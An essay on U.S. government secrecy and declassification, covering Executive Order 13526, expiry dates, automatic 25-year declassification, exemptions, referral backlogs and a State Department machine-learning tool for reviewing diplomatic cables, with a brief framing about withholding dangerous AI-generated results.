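# Limits on secrecy: expiry dates, automatic declassification and appeals, and how they could apply to withheld AI-generated knowledge

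## What official secrecy is and why it tends to outlast its reasons

Official secrecy is a government's practice of keeping information from the public and from most of its own employees, and punishing people who disclose it. In the United States its main instrument is classification, an official decision that information must stay secret because its disclosure could damage national security. Declassification ends that status but does not by itself publish the information, so a declassified file can sit unread in an archive.

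Many secrets matter only for a while, such as the date of an invasion before it happens or a negotiating position before the treaty is signed. Yet files often stay closed for decades afterwards. Governments try to prevent this with expiry dates, automatic deadlines, reviews on request, appeals, and orders that lapse unless renewed. The American versions are the best documented, and they are a possible model for limiting a newer kind of secret, dangerous results that an AI system produces and its developer withholds.

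### How information becomes classified

The current American rules come from President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which lets an official classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have original classification authority, which comes from the president, usually through a written delegation. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it, so the order does not cover a secret that a private company makes and keeps for itself. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations and weapons of mass destruction. Finally, the official must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

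The classification level depends on the expected damage from disclosure. Information is Confidential if disclosure could cause "damage", Secret if it could cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". Officials must choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about which one applies, and must not classify the information at all if they have significant doubt about the need to.

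The tests for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret differ only in their adjectives. The *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997) found that classifiers have long complained that reasonable people disagree about which test applies. The commission, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, was the first body Congress had set up in four decades to study government secrecy, and its report is still the natural starting point on the subject. According to the chapter *Rethinking Classification*, most classifiers chose the middle level, with 71 percent of classified information marked Secret, 20 percent Confidential and 9 percent Top Secret.

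Few people perform original classification, which is the initial judgment that a piece of information needs protection. Many more perform derivative classification, which means quoting, summarizing or restating that information in a new document and carrying the marking forward. An analyst who puts one sentence from a Secret report into a memo must mark that sentence Secret. If the memo draws on several classified sources, it stays classified for the longest period set for any of them. Derivative classifiers need no special authority, and the Moynihan Commission found that they accounted for 94 percent of all classification actions over six years. The commission estimated that three million people in government and industry could mark information as classified.

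The number of original classifiers has fallen sharply, from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s to fewer than 5,400 in 1995. It was 1,661 in fiscal year 2024, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees classification. Fewer original classifiers do not necessarily mean fewer secrets, because one decision can lead to thousands of later documents being classified.

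Much of the copying is done from classification guides, in which original classifiers set out what to protect, at what level, why and for how long. An engineer consulting a missile's guide might find that the missile's range is Secret for 25 years and its length is unclassified. In the 1990s the Defense Department alone had over 2,000 guides. Across the government, many guides ran to hundreds of pages, some contradicted one another, and some agencies failed to update theirs regularly. An outdated entry in a guide can cause new information to be classified even after the reason for the entry has gone.

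The Information Security Oversight Office found similar faults in fiscal 2024, when it examined nine classification guides and judged eight deficient, one of them because it did not properly specify dates or events for declassification. At one agency, none of the employees inspectors interviewed used the guide or knew it existed. Inspectors also found errors in 34 percent of the 161 classified documents they read. The most common error was a missing list of sources, which is sloppy but does not mean the secrecy was needless. The sample was small, and four of the five agencies in it mainly read information that other agencies had classified.

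### Rules that a president can rewrite

Most of this system rests on presidential orders. Franklin D. Roosevelt issued the first in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, and later presidents have repeatedly replaced the rules. The Moynihan Commission noted that over the half century before 1997, a new order followed each time a party regained the White House, except under Kennedy, and some orders reversed the one before. Some officials who disliked an order therefore waited for the next administration. Agencies never fully carried out the declassification provisions of Jimmy Carter's order before Ronald Reagan's order scaled them back.

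A president can also loosen secrecy very quickly. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports President Donald Trump's statement and a former official's warning in response that a person who did not care about cyber exploits, foreign relationships or lives "could declassify a lot".

Nuclear weapons information, known as Restricted Data, is the major exception. The Atomic Energy Act makes it secret from the moment it is created, and the automatic declassification deadlines do not apply to it.

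The Commission wanted a statute for everything else too. Its draft limited classification to ten years unless the agency recertified the need in light of current risks, and ended it after thirty years unless release would demonstrably harm a person or ongoing government activities. Larry Combest, the Commission's vice chairman, supported many of its proposals for legislation but feared that Congress would weaken the law until it gave only the illusion of reform. Congress passed no such law. Two decades later Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*, was still urging legislators to write one, and told them that most of what the Commission had recommended never happened.

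### Why secrets stay secret

Earlier orders had required officials to set a date or event for declassification, but Reagan's let them write "Originating Agency's Determination Required" instead, which set no deadline. In 1992, 95 percent of newly classified documents carried that phrase, according to the Moynihan Commission's *Common Sense Declassification and Public Access*. More than 5 percent of that year's secrets probably had a foreseeable end, which suggests that officials often leave out a deadline when none is required.

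Fear of blame explains much of why secrecy outlasts its reasons. *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (Goitein and Shapiro, 2011) traces this point to a 1956 Defense Department committee, which observed that superiors may severely criticize a subordinate who lets sensitive information out but rarely criticize one who protects too much. "Playing safe" is therefore sensible for the individual. If a released paper helps an attacker, investigators can look for the person who released it, but needless secrecy harms many people at once, and hardly anyone can trace that harm to a particular classification decision.

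Less innocent motives also encourage secrecy. Access to secrets confers status, and one general told a specialist that he read only papers marked Top Secret. Officials can also use secrecy to keep rivals, critics and Congress out of a decision, or to hide mistakes. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official told staff to classify documents about radiation experiments on people if they might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Obama's order forbids classifying information in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. But the ban depends on the classifier's intent, as Goitein and Shapiro point out, and an official who can give even a weak security reason is hard to catch.

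A lot of overclassification is just habit. The Moynihan Commission found that a memo inviting an intelligence agency's employees to a "family day" was classified Confidential because the person who signed it was under cover. Leaving off the name would have made it unclassified. When the Commission's staff asked why certain briefing slides were classified, one answer was "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

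Once a document is classified, keeping it secret takes no further decision, while releasing it takes work. Someone has to find the file, read it, consult other agencies with a stake in it and cut out whatever still needs protection. Bill Clinton's 1995 order aimed at large-scale declassification without line-by-line reading. Most agencies told the Commission that they would read line by line anyway, partly because file descriptions were vague or wrong and partly because they had never released records any other way. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, agencies reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees with declassification as a primary duty in fiscal 2024. Many times that number of people can create classified documents, even if the old estimate of three million is now well off.

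Outsiders have reason to challenge secrecy but can see little of what they would be challenging. The Commission described secrecy as a form of regulation where "the public cannot know the extent or the content of the regulation", in the summary that Cambridge University Press put online as *Secrecy* (2013). Unlike a factory owner, who can read a pollution rule and sue over it, a historian cannot contest a file that she does not know exists. Insiders can at least see improper classification, and Obama's order encourages them to challenge it and forbids retribution, though Goitein and Shapiro found no rewards for doing so. Under the order, a leak does not automatically declassify information, so a document can appear in the newspapers and still be legally secret.

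Nobody knows how much classified material is needlessly secret, and estimates vary widely. In the 1990s, ISOO estimated that between one and ten percent of documents were needlessly classified. A former executive secretary of Reagan's National Security Council thought that only ten percent of classification protected legitimate secrets. The Defense Department's inspector general called the department's process "fundamentally sound". The Moynihan Commission doubted that precise figures would help find a remedy.

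Individual cases are firmer evidence that secrets outlive their reasons, but they don't show how often this happens. A Navy report on shark attacks from the Second World War stayed classified until 1958, when a House subcommittee asked why it was secret. Interviews and an intelligence summary compiled by the 9/11 Commission are still secret, against the commission's stated wishes. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) recommends both for priority declassification.

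### The case for caution

The best reply came from inside the Moynihan Commission, in Combest's *Protecting National Security Secrets in a “Culture of Openness”*. Combest accepted that the government classified too much for too long, but he thought that if the system had to lean one way, it should lean toward secrecy, because a wrong release may do irreparable harm and cost lives. An agency usually cannot get back a paper it wrongly released, whereas it can still release one it wrongly withheld. Obama's order reflects this difficulty by letting officials reclassify information after an authorized release only if, among other conditions, they can recover it without drawing undue attention to it.

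An old report can also still be dangerous to release, because it may point to a living informant. Combest argued that skilled analysts can deduce almost as much from how information was collected as from its content, and that a bulk release gives a hostile intelligence service enough material to find patterns that no American reviewer noticed. Informants and allies who see that happen will confide less. He also objected that mass review pulls trained specialists away from intelligence work.

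This defense is persuasive for the core of the system, and the Moynihan Commission agreed that some information always needs zealous protection, including human sources whose exposure could lead to deaths and anything that would help spread chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The defense is weaker for a file that nobody has opened in thirty years, where no reviewer has checked whether there is an informant to protect. Withholding information can also do permanent damage. Goitein and Shapiro cite the 9/11 Commission's finding that failures to share information contributed to intelligence gaps before the attacks.

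Both camps would have someone read a sensitive record before it is released. They disagree about the records that no one has time to read. Combest would have spent the money on documents of policy or historical significance and left the rest for later, while an automatic deadline releases the rest unless someone acts to stop it.

### Five tools and four questions

Five tools can limit how long a record stays classified, and they apply roughly in this order. First, the official who classifies the information sets a date or event that will end the classification. Most records of lasting value that are still secret after 25 years are declassified automatically, unless the agency has an approved exemption for specific information. Anyone may also ask an agency to reconsider a specified record, through mandatory declassification review. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal, ultimately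 to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which includes several agencies. The fifth tool is renewal, under which a secrecy order lapses after a fixed term unless an official extends it. This kind of rule is called a sunset or expiry clause, and the Moynihan Commission's ten-year limit would have worked in much the same way.

The same four questions apply to each:

- What triggers it: a date, an event, the age of the record, or a request?
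- Who bears the burden of acting, the agency that wants to keep the secret or the person who wants to see it?
- Who decides, and does that person or body have a stake in the answer?
- What happens if nobody acts?

What happens when an agency does nothing matters most where reviewers are scarce. A record with an automatic deadline loses its classified status if the agency doesn't act in time, but a record that someone has requested stays secret until the agency acts. The same file can therefore be declassified under one rule and stay secret under the other, even if both rules apply the same test of damage.

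## Setting an end date when information is classified

The easiest time to set an end date for secrecy is when an official first classifies the information. That official knows why the information matters, while a reviewer decades later may have to guess from an old file. Section 1.5 of Obama's order therefore requires the official to set an end date as part of the original decision. On that date, the information is automatically declassified, even if no one has reviewed it.

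### How an official chooses the date

The detailed instructions are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Duration of classification*, the binding rule that agencies follow in applying the order. The official works through three steps:

1. Look for a date or event less than ten years away that coincides with the end of the information's sensitivity, and use it.
2. If there isn't one, ordinarily set a date ten years after the decision.
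3. If ten years is too short, set a later date, up to 25 years after the decision.

The official writes the result on the document's "Declassify On" line. The document must also include a concise reason for classifying the information, but the order does not require a separate reason for choosing 25 years over ten.

Two kinds of information can stay secret for up to 75 years: the identity of a confidential human source or human intelligence source, and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. The test for these exceptions is stricter than the ordinary one for classification, because the information "should clearly and demonstrably be expected" to reveal the source or the design. A report based on an informant's account qualifies only if it would identify the informant. Instead of a date, the official writes "50X1-HUM" for a human source or "50X2-WMD" for a weapon design.

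Information can stay classified for most of a lifetime. In 2026 the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel upheld the classification of an entire 1963 telegram on human intelligence grounds, according to the Information Security Oversight Office.

Section 1.5 also provides that "No information may remain classified indefinitely." The White House's *Classified National Security Information*, a summary issued with the order, presented this as a first. In practice, the rule requires every secret to have an end date, but officials can move that date, and there is no maximum age. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic declassification exemption markings*, an agency can ask the appeals panel to exempt specific information even at 75 years, and the panel then approves a new end date with no stated upper limit.

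### Moving the date and copying it

An official with authority over the information can extend an ordinary declassification date before it passes, but only to 25 years after the document was written. The official must confirm that the information still meets the standards for classification and make reasonable attempts to notify everyone known to hold it. If nobody extends the date in time, the information is declassified.

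If an agency misses the date, secrecy is much harder to restore. The agency has to reclassify the information one document at a time, and its head, deputy head or senior official for classification has to take part in the work or direct it. Agencies therefore have a good reason to track their deadlines, but a cautious official also has a reason to choose 25 years at the start and avoid the problem.

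A new document that draws on classified sources takes on the longest classification period among them. A document based on a classification guide can instead stay classified for up to 25 years from its own date, so the limit restarts with each new document. If a guide first protects a fact in 2026 and an analyst uses the guide to write a memo in 2040, the order's limit for that memo is 2065.

### Two examples

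Suppose that on March 1, 2026, a Navy official classifies the route of a convoy. The route stops being sensitive once the ships dock, so the official writes "Declassify On: Arrival of convoy". The ships dock on April 9, and from that day the route is unclassified without anyone having to approve it. But an analyst at another agency who holds a copy will probably keep it locked up until they learn that the ships arrived. If the Navy cancels the voyage, the ships never arrive, so the marking no longer sets an end to the classification.

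On the same day, another official classifies a memo about a flaw in a radar that the Navy plans to replace but hasn't set a date for replacing. The official can't identify a date or event within ten years for declassifying the memo, so it gets the standard ten years and is marked "Declassify On: 20360301". If the radar is still in service in early 2036, an official can extend the date to March 1, 2051 at the latest. If no one remembers to do so, the information about the flaw becomes unclassified while ships still depend on the radar.

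In 2030 an engineer quotes the radar memo in a report that also draws on a document classified until 2049, so the report takes that date too. After March 2036, the quoted sentence would be unclassified in the memo but apparently still secret in the report. Someone who had only the report would have no easy way to know that the sentence was no longer classified.

### Dates, events and open-ended markings

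A calendar date is easy to apply because anyone holding the radar memo can check whether the date has passed, even if they know nothing about radar. But the date is a guess, and officials can be tempted to pick one of the ready-made choices, ten or 25 years, without thinking carefully. If the Navy scraps the radar in 2029, the marking will keep the flaw secret for seven more years, even though the radar is no longer in use. Officials are supposed to declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standards for classification, but this depends on someone noticing that it no longer does.

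An event can match the reason for secrecy more closely than a calendar date. "Retirement of the radar" would have ended the secrecy in 2029, or later if the replacement was delayed. An event can also work where no date makes sense, as with some dangerous results from AI systems. But it can be hard to choose an event that people holding the document can recognize. "When no longer sensitive" is useless because it only restates the question. Even retirement can be unclear if the Navy stops using a radar that an ally still uses, and some events are themselves secret.

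Under the current rule, an event used to end secrecy should be less than ten years away, so an official who cannot say whether the radar will be gone by then has to use a date instead. A new rule could combine the two, for instance by ending secrecy when the radar is retired or on March 1, 2036, whichever comes first. Secrecy would then end even if the radar were never retired. But if the radar outlasted the date and nobody extended it, secrecy would end while the radar was still in use.

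If information is classified with no end date, officials don't have to guess when it will be safe to release, and it won't be released by accident because a date was set too early. This matters when releasing a name too soon could get someone killed. But no one ever has to revisit the decision, so the information stays secret until an official finds time to review it or an outsider knows enough to ask for it.

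### What earlier presidents tried

American presidents have tried all of these approaches. Criticism of Harry Truman's 1951 order led Dwight Eisenhower to replace it two years later. Eisenhower's order, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Executive Order 10501*, required classifiers to mark a date or event for ending or lowering the classification "to the fullest extent practicable". A classifier who found this impracticable could omit the date or event, leaving the information classified with no set end.

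In 1961, John F. Kennedy set an automatic schedule for downgrading and declassifying some secrets by sorting classified material into four groups. Group 1, which included foreign governments' secrets and nuclear information, was exempt from the schedule. The wording of the other groups, preserved by the Federation of American Scientists, gave officials wide discretion. Group 2 was for "extremely sensitive" information that agency heads or their designees exempted individually. Group 3 was for anything that needed "some degree of classification for an indefinite period". It dropped one level every twelve years but never became unclassified. Everything else went into Group 4, which dropped one level every three years and became unclassified after twelve.

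Group 3 was the obvious way to avoid the twelve-year limit, since an official could use it without arguing that the information was especially sensitive. Even so, the Atomic Energy Commission opposed declassification based on the passage of time. The JFK Library's *Automatic downgrading and declassification of sensitive information, 1961-1963* lists memoranda and letters about this opposition that run to February 1963, some seventeen months after Kennedy signed the order.

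Richard Nixon issued a new order in 1972, the year after newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He complained that the old system had kept too many papers classified for too long. His order's stated aim was to protect information only "for such period as is necessary" (American Presidency Project). The order shortened the schedule and tied it to the classification level, so that Top Secret documents became unclassified after ten full calendar years, Secret ones after eight and Confidential ones after six. Only officials with Top Secret authority could exempt a document, and only if it fit one of four categories.

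I think the order's own logic shows that tying the duration of classification to its level was a mistake, because the level measures how bad the damage would be, not how long the danger lasts.

The schedule based the length of secrecy on classification level, but more sensitive information doesn't always need longer protection. An invasion date may be Top Secret for a few weeks, while an informant's name in a Confidential report may need protection for life. The schedule also rewarded overclassification, since an official could get four more years of secrecy by choosing Top Secret over Confidential. Obama's order separates the choice of level from the choice of duration.

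Jimmy Carter thought the government still classified too much for too long, and his 1978 order made six years the normal limit at every level of classification. A regulation from the office that negotiated Micronesia's political status, reproduced in FindLaw's *Duration of original classification*, illustrates how strict this limit was. Only the president's personal representative could approve a longer period, and the representative had to record a reason and use the power "sparingly". The longer period could not exceed twenty years, or thirty for foreign information. However, the representative could avoid setting a declassification date by setting a date for review instead. The regulation had no expiry date, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) still included it thirty years after Carter's order had lapsed.

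Carter had told officials to choose the less restrictive option when in doubt, but Ronald Reagan's 1982 order told them to lean toward classification, which fitted poorly with fixed time limits. Officials who could not determine a date or event for declassification could use the open-ended phrase "Originating Agency's Determination Required". A regulation of the period, reproduced in FindLaw's *Duration of classification*, also kept older secrets without a date classified until someone reviewed them. Critics objected that Reagan had undone thirty years of gradually tightening limits on secrecy.

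The table compares what happened to a Top Secret document under each order.

| Order | Normal result | How officials could keep it secret longer |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower, 1953 | No end unless the classifier marked one | Leave out the date or event |
| Kennedy, 1961 | Secret after 3 years, Confidential after 6, unclassified after 12 | Put it in Group 1, 2 or 3 |
| Nixon, 1972 | Secret after 2 years, Confidential after 4, unclassified after 10 | Exempt it under one of four categories |
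| Carter, 1978 | Unclassified within 6 years | Have a senior official set a longer period |
| Reagan, 1982 | No end unless the classifier marked one | Write "Originating Agency's Determination Required" |
| Obama, 2009 | Unclassified within 10 years | Set up to 25 years, or use one of the two exceptions |

Bill Clinton's 1995 order restored a ten-year limit for most new secrets, as the White House's *Highlights of the New Executive Order on Classified National Security Information* (1995) announced. The order's exceptions produced new open-ended markings, "X1" to "X8". Officials still find these markings and Reagan's phrase on old documents. Under the current rule, they can declassify the information or set a declassification date no more than 25 years after the document was created. If they do neither, records of permanent value stay classified until the automatic 25-year deadline.

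### How well officials set dates

Officials seem to set shorter periods when the rules require an end date. In 1992, Reagan's open-ended phrase appeared on 95 percent of new documents. In *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President*, the librarian Gary Price reproduced the office's announcement that agencies had chosen ten years or less in 70 percent of their original classification decisions in fiscal 2011. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one counts documents and the other counts decisions, but the difference is large.

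The 70 percent figure comes from the agencies themselves. It counts officials who thought hard and picked eighteen months together with officials who wrote down ten years out of habit, so it doesn't measure how well they chose. It also leaves out extensions, and some of those secrets may have been kept much longer than planned.

A bigger problem is that the figure covers only original decisions, and most classification is derivative. Derivative documents must copy the longest date among their sources, which pushes them toward longer periods. Suppose a memo draws on three sources, each with an independent 70 percent chance of running ten years or less. The chance that all three do is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so roughly two thirds of such memos would stay classified for more than ten years. With five sources, the share rises to 83 percent. Real sources are not independent, and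 many memos use only one, so this example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

Derivative documents also get their dates from classification guides. The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine guides in fiscal 2024 and found faulty dates in only one. That is fairly encouraging, but the nine came from just three agencies (the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency). A date can also be properly written but too early or too late for the information it covers.

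## Automatic declassification after 25 years

Many classified documents carry an end date copied from another document, and some older ones have no end date. Section 3.3 of Obama's order sets a default deadline for records with permanent historical value. They are automatically declassified on December 31 of the year they turn 25, "whether or not the records have been reviewed". An agency that wants to keep part of a record secret for longer needs permission before that day.

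### One memo's path to the deadline

Suppose that on June 5, 2001, an analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense wrote a Secret memo about the air defenses around a foreign port. The information in one paragraph came from a CIA informant. The National Archives has judged the memo to be of permanent value, so its deadline for automatic declassification is December 31, 2026, the ordinary date for permanent records from 2001.

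The deadline depends on that judgment. Records that the government plans to destroy ordinarily stay classified until their destruction date. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic declassification*, files that the Archives hasn't yet sorted into permanent and temporary have no deadline under section 3.3, so leaving old files unsorted keeps them secret, whether or not anyone intends that. If the Archives later makes a file permanent when the information is already more than 20 years old, the agency gets another five years.

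The department can keep part of the memo secret under nine exemptions. They cover information whose release would:

- reveal a confidential source or a relationship with a foreign intelligence service, or weaken an intelligence method that is in use, available or in development
- help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction
- impair American code systems or codebreaking
- impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in an American weapon system
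- reveal war plans that remain in effect, or parts of old plans that current ones still contain
- seriously harm relations with a foreign government or ongoing diplomacy
- impair officials' current ability to protect the president and certain others
- seriously impair current emergency plans, or reveal current weaknesses in systems, installations or infrastructure
- violate a statute, treaty or agreement that rules out automatic declassification at 25 years

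The agency has to meet the same "clearly and demonstrably" test that applies when officials first set a longer period for informants and weapon designs. Several exemptions depend on present conditions. If the memo contributed to a war plan that is no longer in effect, and no current plan contains any part of that plan, the department can't use the war plan exemption.

The department has to propose an exemption to ISCAP, the interagency appeals panel, between five years and one year before the deadline, so it can't wait until a reviewer opens the memo. The proposal describes the information, explains why it still needs protection, and names a date or an "independently verifiable event" that will end the secrecy. An agency normally makes its case in a declassification guide, which lists the specific information it wants to withhold. The panel can approve the guide or demand changes, and the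 agency head can appeal to the president. According to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*, the records are automatically declassified if the panel doesn't give its approval.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense already has an approved guide, and the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-04* (2026) gives its date as January 2023. A reviewer who opens the memo in 2026 therefore only has to compare it with the guide. The panel approves the rule in advance but doesn't normally see the memo, so an overcautious reviewer can still withhold sentences that the rule wasn't meant to cover.

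Agencies can also exempt an entire series of files if the information in it "almost invariably" falls under one of the nine exemptions. The agency has to describe the series, estimate its volume in cubic feet and explain how it reached that conclusion. Exempting a whole series saves a lot of reading, but it also keeps the harmless pages in the series closed, ordinarily for up to 50 years from their creation.

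### Referral to other agencies

The paragraph from the informant contains CIA information, so the Defense Department can't declassify it alone. Its reviewer has to flag the paragraph for the CIA before the deadline. The National Declassification Center, an office at the National Archives that coordinates this work, then sends it to the CIA on a schedule the center sets. The CIA has one year to answer. If it doesn't, its information in the memo is declassified.

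This is a good rule for a slow agency, but the year begins only when the center makes the referral. Until then, a properly flagged paragraph stays secret even after the 25-year deadline. A memo can wait in the queue for years even though no agency has decided that it still needs protection.

If the CIA exempts the informant's identity, the department could black out that part and release the rest. The Code of Federal Regulations encourages agencies to do this but doesn't require it, so an agency can withhold an entire memo because of one exempt paragraph.

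### Missing the deadline

If nobody opens the memo, it becomes unclassified on December 31, 2026 without any official having to sign anything, even though its pages are still marked "Secret".

The order allows several delays to automatic declassification. If the memo belongs to a block of related files, which can span up to ten years, the deadline is counted from the newest record in the block. An agency can get up to five more years for media that are difficult to review, such as obsolete disks, and up to three years from discovery for records it inadvertently failed to review. So if someone finds the memo in a forgotten box in 2030, the department may be able to keep it classified until 2033.

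That last allowance would be hard to drop, since a forgotten box may well contain informants' names. But it gives agencies less reason to search for the box before the deadline. An agency has to consult ISOO, the classification oversight office, within 90 days of finding the records and explain how it missed them, which at least makes repeated accidents visible.

### Declassified but not published

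Before the public can read the declassified memo online or in a reading room, the agency has to transfer it to the Archives, where staff must process it and make it possible to find. Other laws may still protect personal details or trade secrets in it.

Automatic declassification does little for a historian who is still waiting for the file, and the wait can be long. In December 2024, when the State Department's central files for 1980 were about 44 years old, officials were still working out how to transfer them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation December 9-10, 2024* (2024). The department also had 16,000 cubic feet of paper records left after the Archives' June 2024 deadline for accepting paper. It estimated that digitizing them would cost several million dollars, which it had no funding to cover.

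### Later deadlines at 50 and 75 years

If the panel's approved exemptions cover part of the memo, that part faces further deadlines.

| Age | Deadline for a 2001 record | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | December 31, 2026 | Specific information under one of the nine exemptions |
| 50 years | December 31, 2051 | Human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, plus other specific information in "extraordinary cases" |
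| 75 years | December 31, 2076 | Specific information that an agency proposes to exempt and the panel formally approves |

At 50 years, the informant's identity can stay secret without a new panel decision if release would clearly reveal it. Keeping a weakness in the port's defenses secret would need special approval. At 75 years, keeping the informant's identity secret needs special approval too. The tests for keeping a record secret get harder to meet as it ages, which fits most military secrets but not all, since a person who informed at 20 could still be alive at 95.

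### A deadline that arrived almost seven years late

Clinton's order of April 1995 made automatic declassification the default for permanent records more than 25 years old. Under earlier programs, someone had to select old records and read them. The new order gave agencies five years to review their records, and any they had not exempted would be declassified in April 2000.

In November 1999, five months before the deadline, Clinton moved it to October 2001. He gave agencies until April 2003 for records that involved several agencies or intelligence sources and methods. In March 2003, George W. Bush replaced these dates with December 31, 2006, and that deadline held. Hundreds of millions of pages lost their classified status that night, though the public could not immediately read most of them.

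Agencies declassified the most pages before any deadline had passed. ISOO's annual reports list 196 million pages declassified in fiscal 1996, 204 million in fiscal 1997 and 193 million in fiscal 1998. By the end of fiscal 2001, the total since fiscal 1996 was roughly 900 million. These figures include pages declassified under older review programs, so the new deadline wasn't the only cause. But agencies had good reason to hurry while they believed that any files they hadn't reviewed would be declassified in 2000.

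The annual total fell to 127 million pages in fiscal 1999 and 75 million in fiscal 2000. The extensions may have reduced the pressure, and agencies had probably dealt with the easiest files first. Congress had also made the work much slower.

### Kyl-Lott and page-by-page review

Congress passed the Kyl-Lott amendment in October 1998, amid concern that bulk releases were disclosing nuclear weapons information, which the automatic deadlines don't cover. It required reviewers to check old records page by page for nuclear information unless they had determined that the records were highly unlikely to contain any. Agencies still have to certify this review when they transfer records to the National Archives.

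The Energy Department also looked for nuclear information in records that were already open. By 2006 it had surveyed more than 200 million pages and withdrawn 6,640, or about one in 30,000. The survey had cost about $22 million, or roughly $3,300 per page withdrawn. Most of the withdrawn pages concerned the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where the United States had once kept them, rather than how to build them.

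Whether that money was well spent depends on how much harm releasing the pages could have caused. Withholding a page that would substantially help someone build a bomb would justify spending far more than $3,300, while withholding the former location of a weapon that the military removed decades ago probably wouldn't. The average cost per page is a poor guide when a few pages may account for nearly all the danger. It also doesn't account for researchers being unable to read harmless records while reviewers checked them.

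### The referral queue

Kyl-Lott added another round of review to a process that already had several. A single White House memo can contain information from the Pentagon, the CIA and the State Department, and it may have to be referred to each of them to review its own part. By the end of 2009, such referrals and quality problems in earlier reviews had created a backlog of more than 400 million pages at the National Archives. Obama gave the new National Declassification Center four years to deal with it.

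One remedy is to send fewer referrals. Under the 2026 notice, reviewers are to refer information only to agencies with an approved exemption for it, since no other agency has the right to withhold information that old. Agencies can also waive their interest in whole categories. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026) announced new guidance on which historical information reviewers across the government should send to the State Department. These waivers work only if agencies are willing to let others release their old information and reviewers trust the guidance enough to stop sending referrals just in case.

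### Putting open records back behind closed doors

In early 2006, the historian Matthew Aid revealed that agencies had been quietly removing documents from the open shelves of the National Archives. He and other researchers had copied some of them years earlier. ISOO investigated and reported in April that agencies had withdrawn at least 25,315 records since 1995, in ten separate efforts.

The auditors examined a sample of 1,353 withdrawn records. They judged that 64 percent met the standards for classification, 24 percent clearly did not, and 12 percent were questionable. They also found that the CIA had withdrawn some unclassified records to hide which nearby records it considered sensitive.

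The audit found problems for both sides of the argument over bulk release. In the sample, 64 percent of the records did need protection, so earlier reviews had released real secrets. But agencies had wrongly removed about a quarter of the sample, including papers that researchers already had copies of. Because agencies had searched for sensitive records, the 64 percent figure can't be used to estimate how many open records are dangerous. The 25,315 records they had removed were also a small number compared with the hundreds of millions of open pages.

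### When exemptions become routine

The order allows exemptions for 50-year-old information only in "extraordinary cases", but an updated list from September 2014 showed that most national security agencies had them. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Exemptions from 50 Year Declassification Approved* remarked that "the extraordinary had become quite ordinary". Even the United States Mint had an exemption for 75-year-old information.

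John Fitzpatrick, then ISOO's director, disagreed, replying that the panel had exempted only specific kinds of information and had made some agencies narrow their requests or drop parts of them. The Mint's exemption covered security specifications for the gold depository at Fort Knox, which was built in the 1930s and is still in use. A count of exemptions can mislead because it includes ones like this, where secrecy is reasonable however old the building is.

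The August 2026 notice lists 32 agencies and parts of agencies with approved exemptions at 25 years. Twenty-eight of them also have ordinary exemptions at 50 years, and seven have exemptions at 75. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has all nine kinds of exemption at both 25 and 50 years. At 25 years, 26 of the 32 can use the foreign relations exemption, one of the vaguest.

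These numbers show that permission to withhold records past the 50-year deadline is now normal for a security agency, but not how many pages the agencies withhold or whether the panel was wrong to agree. An outsider would need to know how often each agency uses its exemptions, and for which records, to judge whether Fitzpatrick's defense still holds.

Some of the guides may also be out of date. Agencies must review and update their declassification guides at least every five years, but 22 of the 31 guides listed in the notice had approval dates older than that. Some agencies may have checked their guides and found nothing to change. But several exemptions protect only current capabilities, and a guide from 2018 can't show what is current in 2026 unless someone has checked it since.

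Exemptions can also take effect as soon as a document is created. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2025-01* (2025) explains that agencies may write an approved exemption into the guides they use to classify new documents, if the panel agrees and the information is still in active use. A new document can then be secret for up to 50 years from its creation, and the 25-year deadline never applies to the exempted information.

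### Too few readers

In fiscal 2024, agencies reported the equivalent of 390 full-time employees working on automatic declassification, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. They reported 539 working on requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to answer individual requests for records.

Those 390 people face a growing number of electronic records. Jeffery Charlston, who ran the State Department's review program, wrote in Perspectives on History (2023) that his reviewers could handle at most eight million pages a year, or a little over one terabyte. The Obama Presidential Library alone holds 250 terabytes of digital records, which would take about 200 years to read at that pace. The State Department won't have to review every file, but a tenth of them would still take about 20 years.

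### Teaching a program to review cables

The State Department responded by training a machine-learning program on its reviewers' decisions about diplomatic cables from 1995 and 1996. It started with cables, the formal messages between Washington and its embassies, because they have a consistent layout and already exist in electronic form. In a test on cables from 1997, 99.29 percent of the program's decisions to declassify were correct, as were 81.43 percent of its decisions to withhold.

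The program gives each cable a score between 0 and 1. A low score means the cable resembles ones that people declassified, and a high score means it resembles ones they withheld. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustration in which the program declassifies cables scoring below 0.10, withholds those above 0.90 and leaves the rest to a person.

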